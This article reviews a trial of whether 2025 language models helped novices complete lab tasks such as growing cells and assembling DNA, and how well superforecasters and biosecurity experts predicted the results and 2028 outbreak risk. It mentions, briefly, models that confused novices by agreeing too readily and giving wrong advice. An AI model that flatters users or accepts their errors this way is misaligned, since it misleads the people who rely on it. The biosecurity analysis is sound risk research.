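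Participants' experience may explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and novices could not always recognise the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more sure that not having them was a disadvantage.

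### What each group had predicted

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues reported and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
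| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Superforecasters came closest, but their forecast for the group with models was still far too high. They predicted that 16% would finish, or about 12 of the 77 people, and four did. Virologists predicted 40%, or about 31 people. If the true success rate had been 16%, four or fewer people would have finished in only about one trial in 280.

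The virologists' larger error was about novices without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the real share. Despite their expertise, they judged this worse than any other group. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's designers were also much too optimistic about the novices, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. However, novices found growing cells easier than the designers had expected, though many had assumed it required an apprenticeship.

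The virologists did no worse than the superforecasters at predicting how much AI would help. Their medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, the same as the later statistical estimate for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Both ratios lie within the estimate's interval, so the trial cannot show which was better, and a ratio of two medians need not be what any one forecaster believed. The superforecasters' greater accuracy came from expecting most novices to fail, with or without a chatbot.

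### How firm the ranking is

Statistical tests give the ranking little support. FRI compared the superforecasters' forecasts with those of all the experts and found p-values of 0.727 for the group without models and 0.239 for the group with them. Differences that large would often arise by chance even if superforecasters and experts did not really differ. The lowest p-value was 0.065, for the gap between virologists and everyone else in forecasts for the group with models, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can shift substantially, so they may miss a real difference between the medians. FRI therefore also drew repeated random samples from its respondents to see how often the order changed. Superforecasters remained lowest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples.

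FRI also ranked individuals by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 people would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. The ranking is better evidence that the virologists did badly than that superforecasters beat biosecurity experts. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, and someone who correctly guessed that novices would struggle would have done well on most of them.

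The result also fits a pattern from earlier technology forecasts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did from carbon capture, from chatbots in the laboratory and from language models on mathematics tests. They were closer to the truth than the experts on carbon capture and chatbots, but wrong about the mathematics tests. Unlike those tests, which measure what a model can do alone, the laboratory trial measured what an inexperienced person can do with a model.

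### What the forecasters then believed about 2028

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% before the results. It was 0.18% among the fifth of respondents who best predicted how novices would do in the laboratory, but half of that small group gave answers between 0.01% and 0.725%, so the difference means little.

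Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people in the most accurate fifth, six lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. Their median fell by almost half, from 0.18% to 0.10%, although they had less reason to revise because the results surprised them less. In a group this small, one or two changed answers could account for that drop.

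The panel also forecast the risk for 2028 if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the group without models stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

These three figures lie close to a straight line. Each additional percentage point of success adds a little over 0.02 points of risk, and extending the line back to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%. Taken literally, this means forecasters attributed about two-thirds of the present risk to causes unrelated to how well novices perform, such as laboratory accidents, governments and trained attackers. No forecaster gave that breakdown directly, and the medians are rounded, but it would explain why so many forecasters barely changed their estimates when they learned that novices had done much worse than expected.

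Answers also varied much less in the second round than in the first. Parry and colleagues suggested that this was because forecasters had learned the trial's results and had seen one another's predictions. The survey can't separate these two effects, and people often move toward a group's answer whether or not it is right.

### Why the panel did not say 1.5%

In the earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the 2028 risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. o3 had done so by the time the later panel answered, yet the panel's median was also 0.3%. The panel answered before it knew the trial's results, when most of its members expected the models to help a great deal, so the disappointing results cannot explain its estimate.

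The slightly different outcome cannot be the reason either, because the later question was broader and should have produced a higher figure.

FRI also questioned different people in the later survey, which could matter more. The earlier 1.5% came from experts, many of them laboratory biologists, while superforecasters made up two-fifths of the later panel. But FRI had described superforecasters' answers in the earlier survey as similar to the experts'. Chance differences in who was sampled are not enough to explain the gap either, since at least three-quarters of the later panel answered 1% or less. For the change in membership to explain the whole gap, the later panel would have to consist of people who accepted the fivefold increase but had started from about 0.06%. That is possible because the answers vary so widely, but nothing else about the panel suggests it.

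A third explanation is that forecasts of this "if AI can do X" kind overstate how much people will change their estimates once AI does X. The later panel's own answers provide some evidence of this. Before the results, its median member expected 27% of the novices with models to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. When the panel was asked to suppose that 25% had succeeded, almost the same share, its median risk estimate was 0.7%, more than twice as high.

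The panel's later revision supports the same conclusion. Its conditional forecasts imply that a drop in the success rate from 25% to 5% should cut the risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. When the forecasters learned that the actual rate was 5%, not the 27% they had expected, their median risk estimate fell by only a third.

The forecasters have a partial defence, because the imagined trial took place in 2026. A 25% success rate then would mean that models had improved fivefold in a year, and it would be reasonable to expect further rapid progress by 2028. The same rate in mid-2025 would not imply this. The experts who said 1.5% may also have had broader progress in mind than one test result, so a model passing the test does not necessarily mean that the present risk is 1.5%.

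The third explanation therefore seems the best supported, though the change of people probably contributed too. It also suggests that if a repeat of the trial finds 25% success, the panel's newer figure of 0.7% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what forecasters will then say. Their revised answer would not necessarily be closer to the true risk.

### How far the trial reaches

The work in the trial was easier than an attacker's would be. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Participants did not have to hide anything, and the virus was harmless and easier to produce than influenza. Someone who completed all the tasks would still be a long way from being able to carry out an attack.

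Other features made the task harder. Participants had 156 hours over eight weeks and could not study at home, while Righetti's estimates for the GovAI model suggest that most graduates who succeeded would need at least a year. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models. Of those with access to models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although an image of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result much.

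Righetti, a senior author on the trial, also wrote the GovAI risk model. In a post for METR (2026), he wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside them. He thought this trial should lower estimates of the current risk somewhat, and valued it for measuring how well novices do without AI, which specialists had long disputed. His main AI scenario for GovAI had assumed a gain of ten percentage points in the laboratory, but the observed difference on the trial's main measure was slightly negative.

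The trial tested only novices, and only with models from the summer of 2025. Both restrictions have become more important since.

### What newer models change

As of early November 2026, no repeat of the trial with 2026 models had been published. The closest substitute is a re-examination of the first trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had models to find where they went wrong in assembling DNA.

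One step of that task takes place entirely on a computer, where participants have to choose the right materials and method. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made choices in their final attempt that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as getting past this step, because they had requested the correct ones, but many had also requested incorrect options and then used those. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so the hands-on work seems to have been less of the difficulty than the original count suggested.

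The models had often given wrong advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. If better advice had led all 60 people to workable choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the people without models. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 who chose correctly were likely to be more capable than the rest. For the same reason, completion of all three core tasks would rise by less than success at this one.

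This weakens one reading of the trial, that practical skill is a barrier chatbots cannot affect. Better models can correct mistakes in written advice. The superforecasters' relatively low forecast was right about 2025, but if the effect was small partly because the models gave bad advice, it is less safe to assume that it will stay small. SecureBio, the non-profit that carried out this analysis with RAND, also created the virology test whose relevance the trial had put in doubt, so confirmation from researchers unconnected to the test would be useful.

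Another group of SecureBio scientists went further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection, because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells with only the internet for guidance. But about 94% failed to complete three tasks, even in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed. The trial lasted eight weeks, which may be too short to settle the question.

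SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest flagship model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Developers have also begun to test models on work closer to what laboratories do every day. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI reported improvement between two of its 2026 models, but also areas where models still fall short. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another test, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms a model can carry out by itself.

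None of these tests has beginners do laboratory work. The trial is a reason not to convert such scores directly into estimates of risk, since the models it used had already outperformed most specialists on written tests. But the newer tests cover some of the weaknesses that held back the trial's participants, so improvement on them is more relevant than another high exam score.

AI developers have become less willing to rule out a danger. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the protections it reserves for models that might give such help, but said it was unsure how gains on a test translate to the real world. These statements support the experts' concern but not any particular percentage, because a company can take precautions against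 a danger it doesn't think is likely.

### People who already have training

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices. In exercises that Google and Anthropic ran on their models, AI generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by agreeing too readily, leaving out detail and judging strategy poorly. Specialists can ask precise questions and discard wrong answers, which the novices in the trial often could not do.

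In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The case shows that the concern about trained users is more than hypothetical, although Anthropic's wording leaves the scientists' intent unclear and the case does not show how much Claude helped them.

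The trial did not include people with laboratory doctorates, who account for three-quarters of the expected releases without AI in Righetti's model. If AI helps them more than it helps beginners, the domain experts could have been wrong about the trial and still be right that AI adds substantially to the risk. Righetti wrote for METR that researchers should start piloting trials with expert participants now, though these will be harder to recruit for and score, and will need stricter oversight.

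Repeating the novice trial is more straightforward. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released several new models. Righetti proposed running one about every six months. The panel has already forecast the success rate with models in a repeat, with a median of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Half of its members answered between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which is a narrow range given that their previous median was 27% and the correct answer was 5%. In a group of 77, about five people would finish at a 7% success rate and about 19 at 25%, so a trial of the same size could be enough to distinguish between those rates.
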